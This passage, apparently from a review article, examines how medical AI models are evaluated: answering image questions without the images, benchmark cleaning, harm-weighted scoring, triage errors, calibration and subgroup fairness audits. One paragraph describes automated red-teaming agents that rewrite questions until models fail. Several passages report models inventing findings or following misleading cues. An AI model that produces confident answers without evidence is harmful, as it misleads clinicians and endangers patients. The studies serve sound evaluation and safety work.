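Across six benchmarks and four models, Asadi and colleagues found average mirage scores of 70% to 80% per model. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical benchmarks towards the top. Guessing may account for part of these scores. Their version of VQA-RAD has only yes-or-no questions, so random guesses would be right half the time. If a model scored 70% on it with images, guessing without them would produce a mirage score of 71%.

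They also write that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was greater than the accuracy that images added. The Gemini 3 Pro figures in the table do not fit this claim, because the model scored 37.9% without images and gained 39.9 points with them. The figures may come from a separate run, but they suggest that Gemini 3 Pro got more out of the images than its predecessor did, since it scored higher with them and lower without them.

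### How questions give away their answers

A high mirage score might come from sound medical knowledge applied to a detailed patient history. Asadi and colleagues wanted to find out how well a model could do using only patterns in the questions, so they took Qwen2.5, a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They trained it on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, the chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. Then they tested it on questions that the benchmark's creators had kept private.

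The text-only model beat every leading multimodal model in the comparison and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Some of its explanations were indistinguishable from the reference explanations. Memorised test questions probably don't explain these results, because Qwen2.5 was released about nine months before ReXVQA.

The wording of ReXVQA's questions and options contains enough information to earn a top score, so a hospital cannot take a high score as evidence that a model reads X-rays. One possible cause is the use of language models to write benchmark questions, which can leave patterns that people do not notice. The result does not show that GPT-5 or Gemini answers ReXVQA questions from the wording alone. The comparison with radiologists is also unfair, because the tested model had been trained on 100,000 questions of the same type.

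To find questions that can be answered without the image, developers often tell a model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. Asadi and colleagues tested this method by giving GPT-5.1 questions from three benchmarks without their images, once with no comment and once with a sentence that said the image was missing and asked for a best guess. Accuracy was lower on all three benchmarks with the added sentence. On MMMU-Pro, a general academic benchmark with 30 subjects, it was lower in 23 subjects, higher in five and the same in two.

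The researchers suggest that a model works differently when it behaves as if an image were present, picking up hidden patterns that it does not use when it guesses openly. They infer this from one model's scores and did not examine its internal workings. The extra sentence might simply have made GPT-5.1 more cautious. Whatever the cause, screening by open guessing will miss some questions that a model can answer without the image. MMMU-Pro had already been filtered to remove questions that text-only models could solve, yet GPT-5.1 answered 829 of the benchmark's 1,730 questions correctly without images.

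Familiarity with a benchmark also seems to help models answer without images. Gemini 3 Pro became more accurate without images on MedXpertQA-MM and on MicroVQA, a set of questions about microscope images, when the prompt named the benchmark. The name contains no medical information, so it presumably helped the model draw on something it had learned about the benchmark.

### Repairing a benchmark

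Asadi and colleagues propose a method called B-Clean for getting more use out of existing benchmarks. Testers first give every model they want to compare all the questions without the images. They delete any question that at least one model answers correctly, then test all the models on the remaining questions with the images.

The method removed about three-quarters of the questions from each of three benchmarks. MedXpertQA-MM shrank from 2,000 questions to 514, and Gemini 3 Pro's score on it fell from 77.8% to 52.3%. MicroVQA shrank from 1,042 questions to 240, and GPT-5.1's score fell from 61.5% to 15.4%.

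B-Clean would delete about half of a perfect benchmark because of lucky guesses. A blind guess among five options is right one time in five, so if three models guessed independently, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, of the questions. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that three-quarters of the questions were faulty.

The remaining questions are also unusually hard. B-Clean has probably deleted questions whose text points towards the right answer, so questions whose text points towards a wrong one are over-represented. A model that sensibly combines the history with the image will do badly on these questions. This may be why the three models scored between 15% and 23% on the cleaned MicroVQA, where guessing would give about 20%. Asadi and colleagues warn against treating the new scores as absolute measures or comparing them with the scores of models left out of the cleaning.

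B-Clean only compares the chosen models, and even that comparison needs care. The order of the models changed on two of the three benchmarks, but the margins were small. GPT-5.1 overtook Gemini 2.5 Pro by about ten questions on MedXpertQA-MM, and Gemini 2.5 Pro overtook GPT-5.1 by about five on MMMU-Pro. Gemini 3 Pro came first on all three benchmarks before and after cleaning. A more solid result is that GPT-5.1's eight-point lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro on the full MMMU-Pro disappeared after B-Clean removed the questions that a model could answer without seeing the images.

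### What a pass would show

Deciding what counts as a pass is difficult. Gu and colleagues combine their first five tests into a robustness score, where 1 is best. A model loses marks in the first test if its accuracy drops without images, and in the second if it still beats chance without them. GPT-4o, which usually declined to answer the NEJM questions without an image, scores 0.88 on the first test and 1.00 on the second. GPT-5, which usually answered anyway, scores 0.93 and 0.78. The same refusals lower GPT-4o's score on the first test and raise it on the second, so the combined score is hard to interpret.

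A more useful standard for a tool meant to read images would require it to request a missing image, change its answer when the image shows a different disease, and keep its answer when only the order of the options changes. Meeting this standard would show that the tool's answers depend on the image, but they could still depend on the wrong part of it. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, a study of low back pain, included a stress test with only five questions. Models seemed to rely on the phrase "low back pain" in the prompt and on labels left on the scans that named levels of the spine. Removing the whole scan would also remove the labels, so that test would not reveal such a shortcut on its own. Testers would have to cover only the labels.

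Passing also would not show that the model gives the history the right weight. One way to test this is to remove the text and keep the image. Sinha, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *The Image Was Normal. AI Saw a Heart Attack*, did so in June with six newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one case, a boy had a rash after a rural wrestling trip that included hiking. The reference answer was an infected insect bite, but each of the six models recommended the antibiotic for Lyme disease in all five of its runs. Given only the photograph, they chose the right treatment in 21 of 30 runs.

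The models could evidently get the answer from the photograph, and the story misled them. But this is one of two cases that Mercor, which sells medical test data, chose to publish, so it cannot show how common the problem is. The reference answer also relies partly on the rash having no bull's-eye pattern, but Lyme rashes do not always have one. A doctor who heard about the hiking might reasonably have worried about Lyme disease too.

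Larger studies still leave out tests with inputs removed. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Fine-Grained Image-Interpretation Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models* evaluated models on 298 radiology questions without such a test, so it could not isolate what the images contributed. *Enhancing medical education with AI*, another radiology study, recommends an image-free comparison for future work.

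Newer models have since replaced those tested by Gu and colleagues and by the Stanford team. GPT-4o refused to answer most image questions when the image was missing, while the later GPT-5 usually answered them, so a newer model is not necessarily safer in this respect. A hospital can cheaply test a model it is considering by running a few hundred of its own cases twice, once with the images and once without, using the same software and instructions its staff would use.

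## Safety tests that weigh errors by harm

Stress tests can show whether a model's answer depends on the image, but not how much harm a wrong answer would do. Accuracy doesn't measure harm either, because it counts a needless appointment and a missed stroke as one error each. *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, a systematic review, warns that the growing number of accuracy studies can make models seem readier than they are.

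Suppose a model sorts 1,000 patients into emergencies and non-emergencies. It misses 50 emergencies and makes 100 needless referrals, so its accuracy is 85%. If a missed emergency counts as 20 units of harm and a needless referral as 1, the missed emergencies cause 1,000 units (50 × 20) and the needless referrals cause 100 (100 × 1), so a third of the errors cause 91% of the harm.

A more cautious model might miss only 10 emergencies but make 300 needless referrals. Its accuracy would be lower, at 69%, but it would rank higher on harm, with a score of 500 instead of 1,100. That ranking depends on counting a missed emergency as 20 times as bad as a needless referral. If the weight is *w* instead of 20, the two models score 50*w* + 100 and 10*w* + 300, which are equal when *w* is 5. The cautious model does less harm if *w* is above 5, and the other model does less harm if it is below 5.

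The right value of the weight *w* depends on the disease and on local conditions, and no dataset contains it. For example, a needless referral burdens a patient more when the hospital is four hours away. Researchers and doctors tend to choose the weights, although patients bear the consequences, so it helps to publish the ranking under several sets of weights.

### Rating the harm in medical advice

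In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a severity-weighted benchmark from questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists. The text-only benchmark has 100 cases in ten specialties, plus ten versions of each case altered in ways that should not change the advice. The current version includes tests from May and June 2026.

For each case, the team listed actions a doctor might take, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. Three board-certified physicians rated each of the 4,249 actions from 1 to 9. A 9 means omitting the action could cause severe harm, a 1 means taking it could cause severe harm, and ratings from 4 to 6 mean the balance is uncertain. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it as severe.

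Mild, moderate and severe errors have weights of 1, 8 and 24 in the overall score. Wu and colleagues tried many combinations and chose the lowest weights at which small changes hardly affected the ranking of the models. The weights don't reflect a judgment that a severe error is 24 times as bad as a mild one, so weights based on patients' own priorities could produce a different ranking.

A plain average of harm scores also gives errors weights. *IatroBench* (2026), another text-only benchmark, scores the harm from missing advice from 0 to 4. On one scenario, GPT-5.2 scored 4, while the Claude Opus, Gemini, DeepSeek and Mistral models each scored 1. Averaging treats that 4 as equal to the four scores of 1 combined, but a doctor might not consider them equally harmful.

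NOHARM's main results cover 20 general and medical language models and four clinical tools that search medical references before they answer. Following their advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, compared with 37% for doing nothing. The clinical tools had the lowest error rates. More than 80% of severe errors were omissions, in which the model left out something the patient needed.

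The grading probably overstates the omissions. An AI grader often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it, and many of the omissions concerned counselling or follow-up. The percentages also rest on the assumption that a doctor would treat the advice as complete. In a linked randomised study, 101 generalist physicians wrote better plans with GPT-5.4 than with conventional resources, but they often left out appropriate actions that the model had suggested.

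NOHARM's error rates do not apply to images. Wu and colleagues argue that much of what medical tests assess is in the text, because models score well on image benchmarks without the images, but flawed questions can also produce such scores. NOHARM's rating method could apply to images, because physicians can use it to rate each finding that an X-ray report might omit or invent.

### Kinds of error

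A test for an image-reading model needs to distinguish at least five errors:

| Error | Example | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Missed urgent finding | Calling an X-ray normal when the hip is broken | Delayed surgery |
| Invented finding | Reporting a lung nodule that is not on the scan | Needless biopsy |
| Wrong side or location | Placing a left hip fracture on the right | Procedure on the wrong side |
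| Unsafe treatment | Repeating a drug that caused a severe reaction | A worse reaction |
| False reassurance | Telling someone with a serious asthma attack to wait a day | Respiratory failure at home |

A mirage is an extreme case of an invented finding, since the whole image is missing. But a model can also recommend unsafe treatment when it is given all the facts. In one NOHARM case, a woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of the immunotherapy drug nivolumab. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose, but Gemini 2.5 Pro described giving it more slowly, with extra medication, as reasonable.

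### Hip fractures and a misleading cue

In April 2026, Gan-Or, Ankol and colleagues (2026, *Between Accessibility and Reliability*) gave GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro pelvic X-rays of 214 patients with hip fractures confirmed by surgeons. Each model read every X-ray six times, with different information in the prompt. In some runs the prompt stated that there was a fracture, and in one of these the researchers deliberately named the wrong side.

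| Task | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Find a fracture from the X-ray alone | 87.9% | 94.4% |
| Find it and name the correct side | 79.0% | 80.4% |
| Name the side, told there is a fracture | 86.0% | 85.5% |
| Same, with the correct side in the prompt | 90.7% | 97.7% |
| Same, with the wrong side in the prompt | 66.4% | 57.0% |

Gemini missed 12 fractures and GPT-5.4 missed 26, so Gemini looks much safer if only missed findings count. But Gemini also failed to name the correct side for 30 of the fractures it found, compared with 19 for GPT-5.4. When both kinds of error are counted, the models differ by only three patients.

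Every X-ray in the study showed a fracture, so a program that always answered "fracture on the left" would have found all of them and named the correct side for half. The results cannot be used to estimate how often the models would call a healthy hip broken, or to calculate specificity or positive predictive value.

Gan-Or and colleagues compare each model's score with a wrong hint to its score with a correct one, and find drops of 24 points for GPT-5.4 and 41 for Gemini. These drops combine the benefit of a correct hint with the harm from a wrong one. Compared with no hint, the wrong hint still lowered GPT-5.4's score by about 20 points and Gemini's by about 29, which means they gave the wrong side for 42 and 61 more patients, respectively. A model may reasonably give a doctor's note some weight, but a safe response would point out that the note and the X-ray disagree.

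The models were worse at details that affect the choice of operation. When they were told only that there was a fracture and had to judge whether the broken ends had shifted, GPT-5.4 was right in 59% of the relevant cases and Gemini in 42%. The ends had shifted in 86% of those cases, so answering "shifted" every time would have been more accurate than either model.

### Calibration and abstention

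A doctor could catch more of these errors if the model's confidence fell when it was likely to be wrong. Calibration is the agreement between the confidence a model states and how often it is right. To measure it, testers group the answers by stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. If a model states 95% confidence in 200 answers and 150 are correct, its accuracy for the group is 75% and the gap is 20 points. A common summary, the expected calibration error, averages these gaps:

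expected calibration error = sum over groups of (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|.

Even a well-calibrated model's confidence may not help a doctor decide which answers to check. A model that is right 75% of the time and always states 75% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. Gan-Or and colleagues compared the confidence scores of right and wrong answers about the general type of fracture. GPT-5.4's median score was 93 out of 100 when it was right and 91 when it was wrong. Gemini's was 95 in both cases.

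When 25 of the X-rays were run five times each, GPT-5.4 gave the same answer every time for 21 and Gemini for only 10, although Gemini reported higher average confidence. Different sampling settings may explain part of this. Disagreement between repeated runs might be a better warning of error than stated confidence, but the study did not test that.

Calibration also determines whether severity weights can guide a decision. If a missed emergency has a weight of 20 and an unnecessary referral has a weight of 1, sending home a patient with probability *p* of being an emergency has an expected harm of 20*p*, while referring them has an expected harm of 1 − *p*. Referral is better when *p* is above 1/21, or about 4.8%. If the true probability is 10% but the model estimates 3%, following this rule sends home a patient who should go to hospital.

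A model abstains when it declines to answer, or asks for more information, because the evidence is insufficient. Testing this requires some cases with enough evidence and some without, because a model that always declines makes no mistakes but is useless. Testers report how often the model declines in each set of cases. They can also report its coverage, which is the share of cases it answers, and the error rate among those answers. A harm-weighted score would add a penalty for each abstention to account for burdens such as the radiologist's time.

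Many studies use scoring that discourages abstention. The hip-fracture study counted "uncertain" answers as wrong, so a model that abstained scored no better than one that guessed incorrectly.

*When conviction outpaces evidence* tested whether three models would hold back from unsupported diagnoses in text-only conversations about adult ADHD. The models responded to 24 scenarios, eight of which never contained enough evidence for a diagnosis. They exceeded the study's diagnostic limits in 9.6% of responses when the user supplied more clinical evidence, and in 22.2% when the user only became more convinced of having ADHD.

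### ChatGPT Health and missed emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health service for the public, on January 7, 2026. Within four days, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York had tested it on written cases, as reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026). They used 30 scenarios in two versions, one with symptoms and history only and the other with test results or examination findings. They ran the resulting 60 cases under 16 conditions, varying details such as whether a friend had played down the symptoms, and collected 960 responses. The service, which then used a version of GPT-5 mini, had to choose among staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency department.

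In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (51.6%), the system recommended care within 24 to 48 hours rather than emergency care. It also recommended too much care in 83 of 128 responses to patients who could have stayed at home. There were more unnecessary appointments than missed emergencies, but if each unnecessary appointment had a weight of 1 and each missed emergency a weight of 20, the weighted totals would be 83 for the appointments and 660 for the emergencies.

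The 51.6% figure comes from only four cases covering two conditions. Of the 33 errors, 28 involved asthma attacks and five involved diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. In another 128 responses about stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, the service never recommended too little care. The study is good evidence of a problem with emergencies that develop gradually, but it does not show that ChatGPT Health misses half of all emergencies.

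Adding test results and examination findings raised overall accuracy from 54.6% to 77.9%. In emergencies, however, errors rose from 15 to 18 of 32 responses. Chance could explain that rise, but the gain in overall accuracy did not bring fewer emergency errors.

Extra information also affected whether the service showed its crisis-line banner for people with suicidal thoughts. For a man who had thought about taking a lot of pills, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when no laboratory results were given and in none of the 16 when normal results were included.

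An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was misleading because health conversations in ChatGPT do not usually unfold this way. The study's prompt did prohibit clarifying questions. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) examined the effect of such rules by giving the same 60 cases to six other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

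With the original prompt, these models recommended too little care in 17% of responses to the four emergency cases. The rate was 50% when the researchers rewrote the cases in patients' language and allowed free-text answers, and 21% when they asked for a single letter in reply to the rewritten cases. Many of the free-text answers told the patient to be seen that day, and to go to the emergency department if a blood test was abnormal. Two AI judges scored this advice as care within 24 to 48 hours. A physician who reviewed some of the answers thought the emergency department was not the only defensible choice for the asthma patient.

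This supports OpenAI's complaint that the format matters, but it does not show that ChatGPT Health is safe, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test it. The highest error rate came from free-text answers, which are closer to ordinary use than single-letter answers. A fairer test would let the model ask questions and give it scripted replies before scoring its advice. For the same reason, a test of an image-reading tool would be fairer if it scored the full report that staff would receive.

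### Disordered and misleading histories

Real patients often give long, emotional or contradictory accounts. In *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*, Shen, Wu and Yu (2026) gave seven models 240 text-only cases, first as clean summaries and then with changes that included irrelevant detail, emotional language, events out of order, and statements that contradicted the test results. They measured the flip rate, the share of initially correct judgements that a model reversed after the change.

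GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max each reversed only about 5% of their judgements about which problem was most urgent. When faced with contradictions, GPT-5 reversed 27% of its correct judgements and DeepSeek 6%, though with 40 cases the difference is only a few patients. In one case, laboratory results pointed to alcohol-related liver disease, but GPT-5 dropped the diagnosis when the patient firmly denied drinking. A small Qwen model reversed 50% with extra medical training and 27% without it, so a model labelled "medical" isn't necessarily safe.

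A low flip rate can also be misleading, because a model that overlooks the same finding in both versions won't change its answer. A compressed Qwen model had the lowest rate on the urgency cases but was poor at picking out relevant information from noisy histories.

Red-teaming is a deliberate search for inputs that make a system fail. *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine*, published in Nature Health in July 2026, describes AI agents that automate this search. The agents tested 15 language models for robustness, privacy, bias and invented facts. When a model answers correctly, the agents alter the question and try again. In an example from MCML's *Gaps in the Benchmark* (2026), a patient with a rash anxiously mentions that their father recently had a heart attack.

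*Beyond Benchmarks*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that the models' median accuracy on MedQA, a text-only exam, was above 80%, but that 94% of the initially correct answers failed the robustness tests. The 94% doesn't estimate the failure rate with ordinary patients, because the agents were looking for changes that would cause failure. If a model withstood each change 75% of the time, 94% of its correct answers (1 − 0.75¹⁰) would still fail at least one of ten independent changes. The figure also doesn't measure how harmful the new answers were.

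Similar failures probably occur in image tasks, since the hip-fracture models followed a false statement about the side even though they had the X-ray. But text-only tests cannot measure how often a model misses a finding or puts it in the wrong place.

### Safety scores and rare failures

Some safety tests, such as MedGuard, do not weigh errors by harm. UVA Research News' *Study Finds AI Still Falls Short on Safety* (2026) describes MedGuard as a set of 1,000 text questions about fairness, privacy, resistance to manipulation, tolerance of errors, and truthfulness. Aidong Zhang of the University of Virginia and colleagues tested 16 models, which did worse on these questions than on ordinary medical ones. The lowest average score, 0.11 out of 1, was for giving the same prediction when only the patient's race changed. Five medical professionals answered 200 of the questions and on average outperformed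 the four models chosen for comparison. Instructing the models to behave safely improved their scores slightly and inconsistently.

*Ensuring Safety and Trust*, the preprint of the MedGuard study, ranks models by their average accuracy over ten aspects of safety. A high score for handling spelling mistakes can therefore offset a low score for protecting confidential records.

A correct answer can still contain unsafe advice. *Top AI Models Pass Clinical Checks but Retain Blindspots* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a study in the Journal of Medical Internet Research about caregivers' written questions on children's vision problems and ADHD. Clinicians assessed four models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, without knowing which model had written each answer. In one stage, the models recommended the correct course of action in 477 of 480 responses, but eight responses contained a safety failure.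 At least five responses were therefore both correct and unsafe. In a stage with more complex scenarios, 339 of 360 responses were correct and 13 contained a safety failure.

The failures came from two groups of related prompts in the first of these stages and two scenarios in the other. A test that happened to omit those four topics would have found no failures.

Small tests easily miss rare errors. *A cross-sectional comparison of five large language models*, a study of patients' questions about vision loss from brain disease, warns that this applies to its 30 responses per model. If a model makes no serious errors in *n* independent cases, its true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, at 95% confidence. That is 10% after 30 cases and 1% after 300. Showing that serious errors occur in fewer than one case in 1,000 would take about 3,000 cases with no serious errors.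 It would take more if many of the cases were variants of one another, because a model that fails on one variant tends to fail on the others.

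## Audits of performance across patient groups

A model with few serious errors overall may still make most of them in one kind of patient. An audit checks for this by calculating results separately for subgroups of patients defined by characteristics such as sex, age, race or skin tone. Audits have found large gaps between subgroups, but the size of a gap depends on the fairness measure, the mix of diseases and the number of patients. Many published audits are too small to support firm conclusions.

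### Measures of fairness

A model has equal false-negative rates if it misses the same share of ill patients in every subgroup. This standard suits screening, where the main danger is sending an ill person home. The underdiagnosis disparity is the difference between two subgroups in the share of ill patients the model labels healthy. If it misses 10% of ill men and 15% of ill women, the disparity is five percentage points.

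Equalized odds is stricter because it also requires equal false-positive rates, so that healthy people in every subgroup face the same risk of a false alarm. Calibration within groups requires predicted risks to match actual rates of disease in each group. If a model gives some women and some men a 30% risk of disease, 30% of each group should turn out to be ill. Worst-group performance is the model's result for the subgroup on which it performs worst.

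Some studies compare accuracy across patient groups. In *Fairness-Aware Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Medical Glaucoma Diagnosis*, Gu, Liu and colleagues (2025) prefer accuracy to equalized odds because they think equalized odds can hide large accuracy gaps. Their example is a model that correctly identifies 80% of ill people and 80% of healthy people in each of two groups, yet is right for 70% of one group and 90% of the other. This is impossible, because such a model would be right for 80% of people in any group. Accuracy can differ between groups under equalized odds if sensitivity and specificity differ from each other, but the gap then comes from the proportion of ill people in each group.

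### Why the measures conflict

Suppose a model has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity in two groups of 1,000 people, and the disease is twice as common in one group as in the other.

| | 10% are ill | 20% are ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill and flagged | 90 | 180 |
| Ill and missed | 10 | 20 |
| Healthy and flagged | 90 | 80 |
| Healthy and cleared | 810 | 720 |
| Positive predictive value | 90 of 180 = 50% | 180 of 260 = 69% |

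The model satisfies equalized odds, but patients who test positive have a 50% chance of disease in one group and a 69% chance in the other. If the software shows the same risk for every positive result, that risk will be wrong for at least one group, so the model is not calibrated within groups.

Rearranging the formula for positive predictive value (PPV) shows what it would take to fix this:

false-positive rate = sensitivity × [prevalence ÷ (1 − prevalence)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV].

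Raising the PPV to 69% in the group with less disease, while keeping sensitivity at 90%, would require cutting that group's false-positive rate from 10% to 4.4%. A positive result would then be equally likely to be correct in both groups, but healthy people in the other group would be more than twice as likely to get a false positive. The two groups can have the same PPV and the same error rates only if the disease is equally common in both or the model makes no errors.

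An auditor has to choose a measure that fits the intended use. For a tool that decides which patients get further review, the rate of missed disease probably matters most. If doctors will use the tool's risk estimate to decide on a biopsy, calibration matters more.

### CheXzero and the radiologists

Concern about bias in chest X-ray models predates the current generation of models. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier findings that X-ray classifiers underdiagnosed Black patients and that models could predict a patient's self-reported race from medical images far better than radiologists could.

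Unlike those classifiers, which learned from disease labels, CheXzero learned by matching X-rays with radiologists' reports. To look for pneumonia, it compares an X-ray with the sentences "The patient has pneumonia" and "The patient has no pneumonia" and picks the better match. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025; preprint 2024) examined CheXzero using about 859,000 images from five datasets: MIMIC, CheXpert and NIH from the United States, PadChest from Spain and VinDr from Vietnam.

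On 666 CheXpert images, CheXzero was at least comparable in accuracy to three radiologists, with areas under the ROC curve of 0.917 for a widened centre of the chest, 0.938 for fluid around the lungs and 0.919 for cloudy areas in the lungs. But its underdiagnosis rates differed more by sex, age and race than the radiologists' did on average, especially between White men and Black women.

On MIMIC, CheXzero was more likely to label ill patients as having no finding if they were women, Black or aged 18 to 40. This error was even more common in some subgroups defined by two or more characteristics, such as Black women. Among women, the error rate differed by about 20 percentage points between those aged 18 to 40 and those over 80.

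PadChest has labels for many more findings. Of the 48 that the researchers analysed, 31 had a gap of more than five points between the sexes, and 45 had a gap of more than 20 points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80.

A simple classifier trained on CheXzero's internal representation of X-rays could distinguish Black patients from others with an area under the curve of 0.78, where 0.5 is chance. Three radiologists who tried to identify race from the same 480 X-rays did only slightly better than chance. The comparison favours the model because only the classifier was trained for this task. The result does not show that CheXzero uses race to detect disease.

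CheXzero is older and much more limited than current generalist models. It cannot take a history or write a report, and it receives X-rays shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels. Its results show that a model can match experts on average and still have large performance gaps between patient groups, but they don't measure those gaps in GPT-5.4 or MedGemma.

### How many patients an audit needs

A rough formula gives the number of ill patients needed in each of two subgroups to detect a difference between false-negative rates *p*₁ and *p*₂:

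patients per subgroup = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The constant 7.85 gives the audit an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (its power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm when no difference exists. Telling a 10% rate from a 15% rate takes about 680 ill patients per subgroup. If 5% of patients have the disease, finding that many takes about 13,600 patients per subgroup. Black patients account for 5.4% of the images in CheXpert, so an unselected sample with the same mix would need about 250,000 patients to include 13,600 Black patients. Auditors can save much of this work by deliberately selecting ill patients from each subgroup.

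CheXpert's radiologist-labelled test set is far too small to compare performance across patient groups. If 5.4% of its 666 images come from Black patients, that is about 36 images, including those of healthy people. If 15 of the 36 show a particular finding, each additional missed case raises the false-negative rate for that finding among Black patients by almost seven percentage points.

Yang, Liu and colleagues nevertheless report a *P* value of about 10⁻¹³¹ for the sex disparity in one finding on this set. The whole set gives only one value for the disparity, so the test apparently compared values calculated from 1,000 resamples of the set. Such a *P* value gets smaller as more resamples are drawn, even if the number of patients stays the same.

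The PadChest results have a similar weakness. The largest sex gap, 24.1 points for multiple lung nodules, comes from 102 images, 51 per sex. The published 95% confidence interval runs from 22.5 to 26.0 points, but with so few images the uncertainty should be roughly 12 to 19 points in either direction.

Chance may also account for some of the 31 sex gaps above five points. If a finding appears in 50 men and 50 women and the model misses 25% of cases in both sexes, chance alone will produce a gap above five points more than half the time. With 500 men and 500 women, it will do so about 7% of the time. Sampling error can't explain the age gap on MIMIC, where each group of women had more than 25,000 images.

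Even large datasets can contain too few patients from some groups for an audit. In *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models*, Kale and Bajwa (2026) built a balanced test from the 112,120 X-rays in the NIH dataset, but they had to leave out pneumonia because only five cases came from men aged 80 or over. *Longitudinal symptom severity tracking in vagus nerve stimulation patients*, a study of text-only models, describes its equity analysis as exploratory, and one of its test sets included only one Asian and two Black participants.

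### Audits of newer models

In March and April 2026, Haupt, Bischoff and colleagues tested how well GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro detected an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs and fluid around the lungs on CheXpert images (*Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Cardiopulmonary Findings on Chest Radiographs*, 2026). For each finding, they selected 375 men and 375 women who had it, and the same numbers who did not. These samples are large enough to distinguish a 10% false-negative rate from a 17% one.

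Sensitivity hardly differed between the sexes. The clearest gaps were in false alarms. Gemini correctly ruled out an enlarged heart in 49.3% of unaffected men but only 40.5% of unaffected women, and Claude correctly ruled out fluid in the lungs in 49.9% of unaffected men but only 42.4% of unaffected women. These gaps could be real, but the study made 27 comparisons between the sexes (three measures for three models and three findings), and one or two such gaps would be expected by chance.

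A small gap between groups can also mean that a model performs poorly for every group. GPT-5.4 detected only 4.3% of cases of fluid in the lungs, so there was little room for a difference between men and women. In a more extreme case, Kale and Bajwa found that the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL and a medical model derived from it, HuatuoGPT-Vision, missed all 432 collapsed lungs in the NIH test. Their false-negative rate was 100% for both sexes and every age group, so the underdiagnosis disparity was zero. The 4-billion-parameter MedGemma detected 38% of the same cases.

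*LMOD+* (2025), a benchmark of eye images, found no consistent differences in model performance by age or sex. But several models had an accuracy of about 0.50 and an F1 score of about 0.67, the scores a model would get by answering "diseased" every time on a test with equal numbers of ill and healthy patients. *LMOD+* advises caution in drawing conclusions about fairness because most of the models performed poorly.

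For models that write X-ray reports, Bhosale, Wasi and colleagues (2026), in *FairLLaVA*, try to account for this by combining quality and fairness in one number:

equity-scaled score = overall score ÷ (1 + gap between best and worst group).

In Bhosale and colleagues' results on PadChest, a report-writing model called LLaVA-Rad scored 39.8 on GREEN, a measure based on clinically significant errors, and the small MedGemma scored 11.5. But MedGemma had the higher equity-scaled score for age, 2.01 to 1.22. These scores imply a gap between age groups of about 32 points for LLaVA-Rad and 5 for MedGemma. If the overall score is a plain average of the three age groups, LLaVA-Rad's worst group scored at least 18.7 and MedGemma's best group scored at most 14.7, so the formula gives the higher score to the model that writes worse reports for patients of every age. Bhosale and colleagues warn that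 poor overall performance explains some of the high equity-scaled scores.

Failing to find a significant gap is also weak evidence of fairness. *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning* (2026) compares report quality across sex, age and race, finds no significant differences and concludes that performance is equitable. Yet the average score was 1.13 for White women and 0.92 for non-White women, about 19% lower. An audit that cannot rule out a gap this large does not show that the groups receive equally good reports.

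*DUCX* (Xu, Jin and Li, 2026) audited AI agents that answer questions about chest X-rays by calling specialised tools. Five language models, including Gemini 3 Flash, were used to direct the agents. In one test with Qwen3-VL, accuracy differed by only 2.1 points between patients under 60 and those aged 60 or over, but the equalized-odds gap was 20.8 points (95% interval 8.9 to 33.7). With Gemini 3 Flash, that gap was 9.9 points.

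The study measures the size of each gap regardless of which group does worse, so any chance variation counts as a gap and the intervals can hardly ever reach zero. Randomly shuffling the patients' age labels many times would show how often a gap of 20.8 points appears by chance.

### Skin tone

Dermatologists commonly describe skin tone with the Fitzpatrick scale, which has six types, from very light skin that always burns in the sun to very dark skin that never does. *CAMEO* (2026) explains that redness, an early sign of burns, infection and pressure sores, often looks purple, brown or grey on the two darkest types. A model trained mostly on light skin may therefore miss it.

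Estimates of skin tone's effect on diagnosis vary. Gu, Liu and colleagues cite accuracy 10% to 20% lower on darker skin. *Disease Burden over Skin Tone* (2026) reports that pooled analyses show a gap of a few points in the area under the ROC curve, and it finds a small effect in its own measurements. It asks whether a different mix of diseases lowers a model's performance in a new clinic more than skin tone does.

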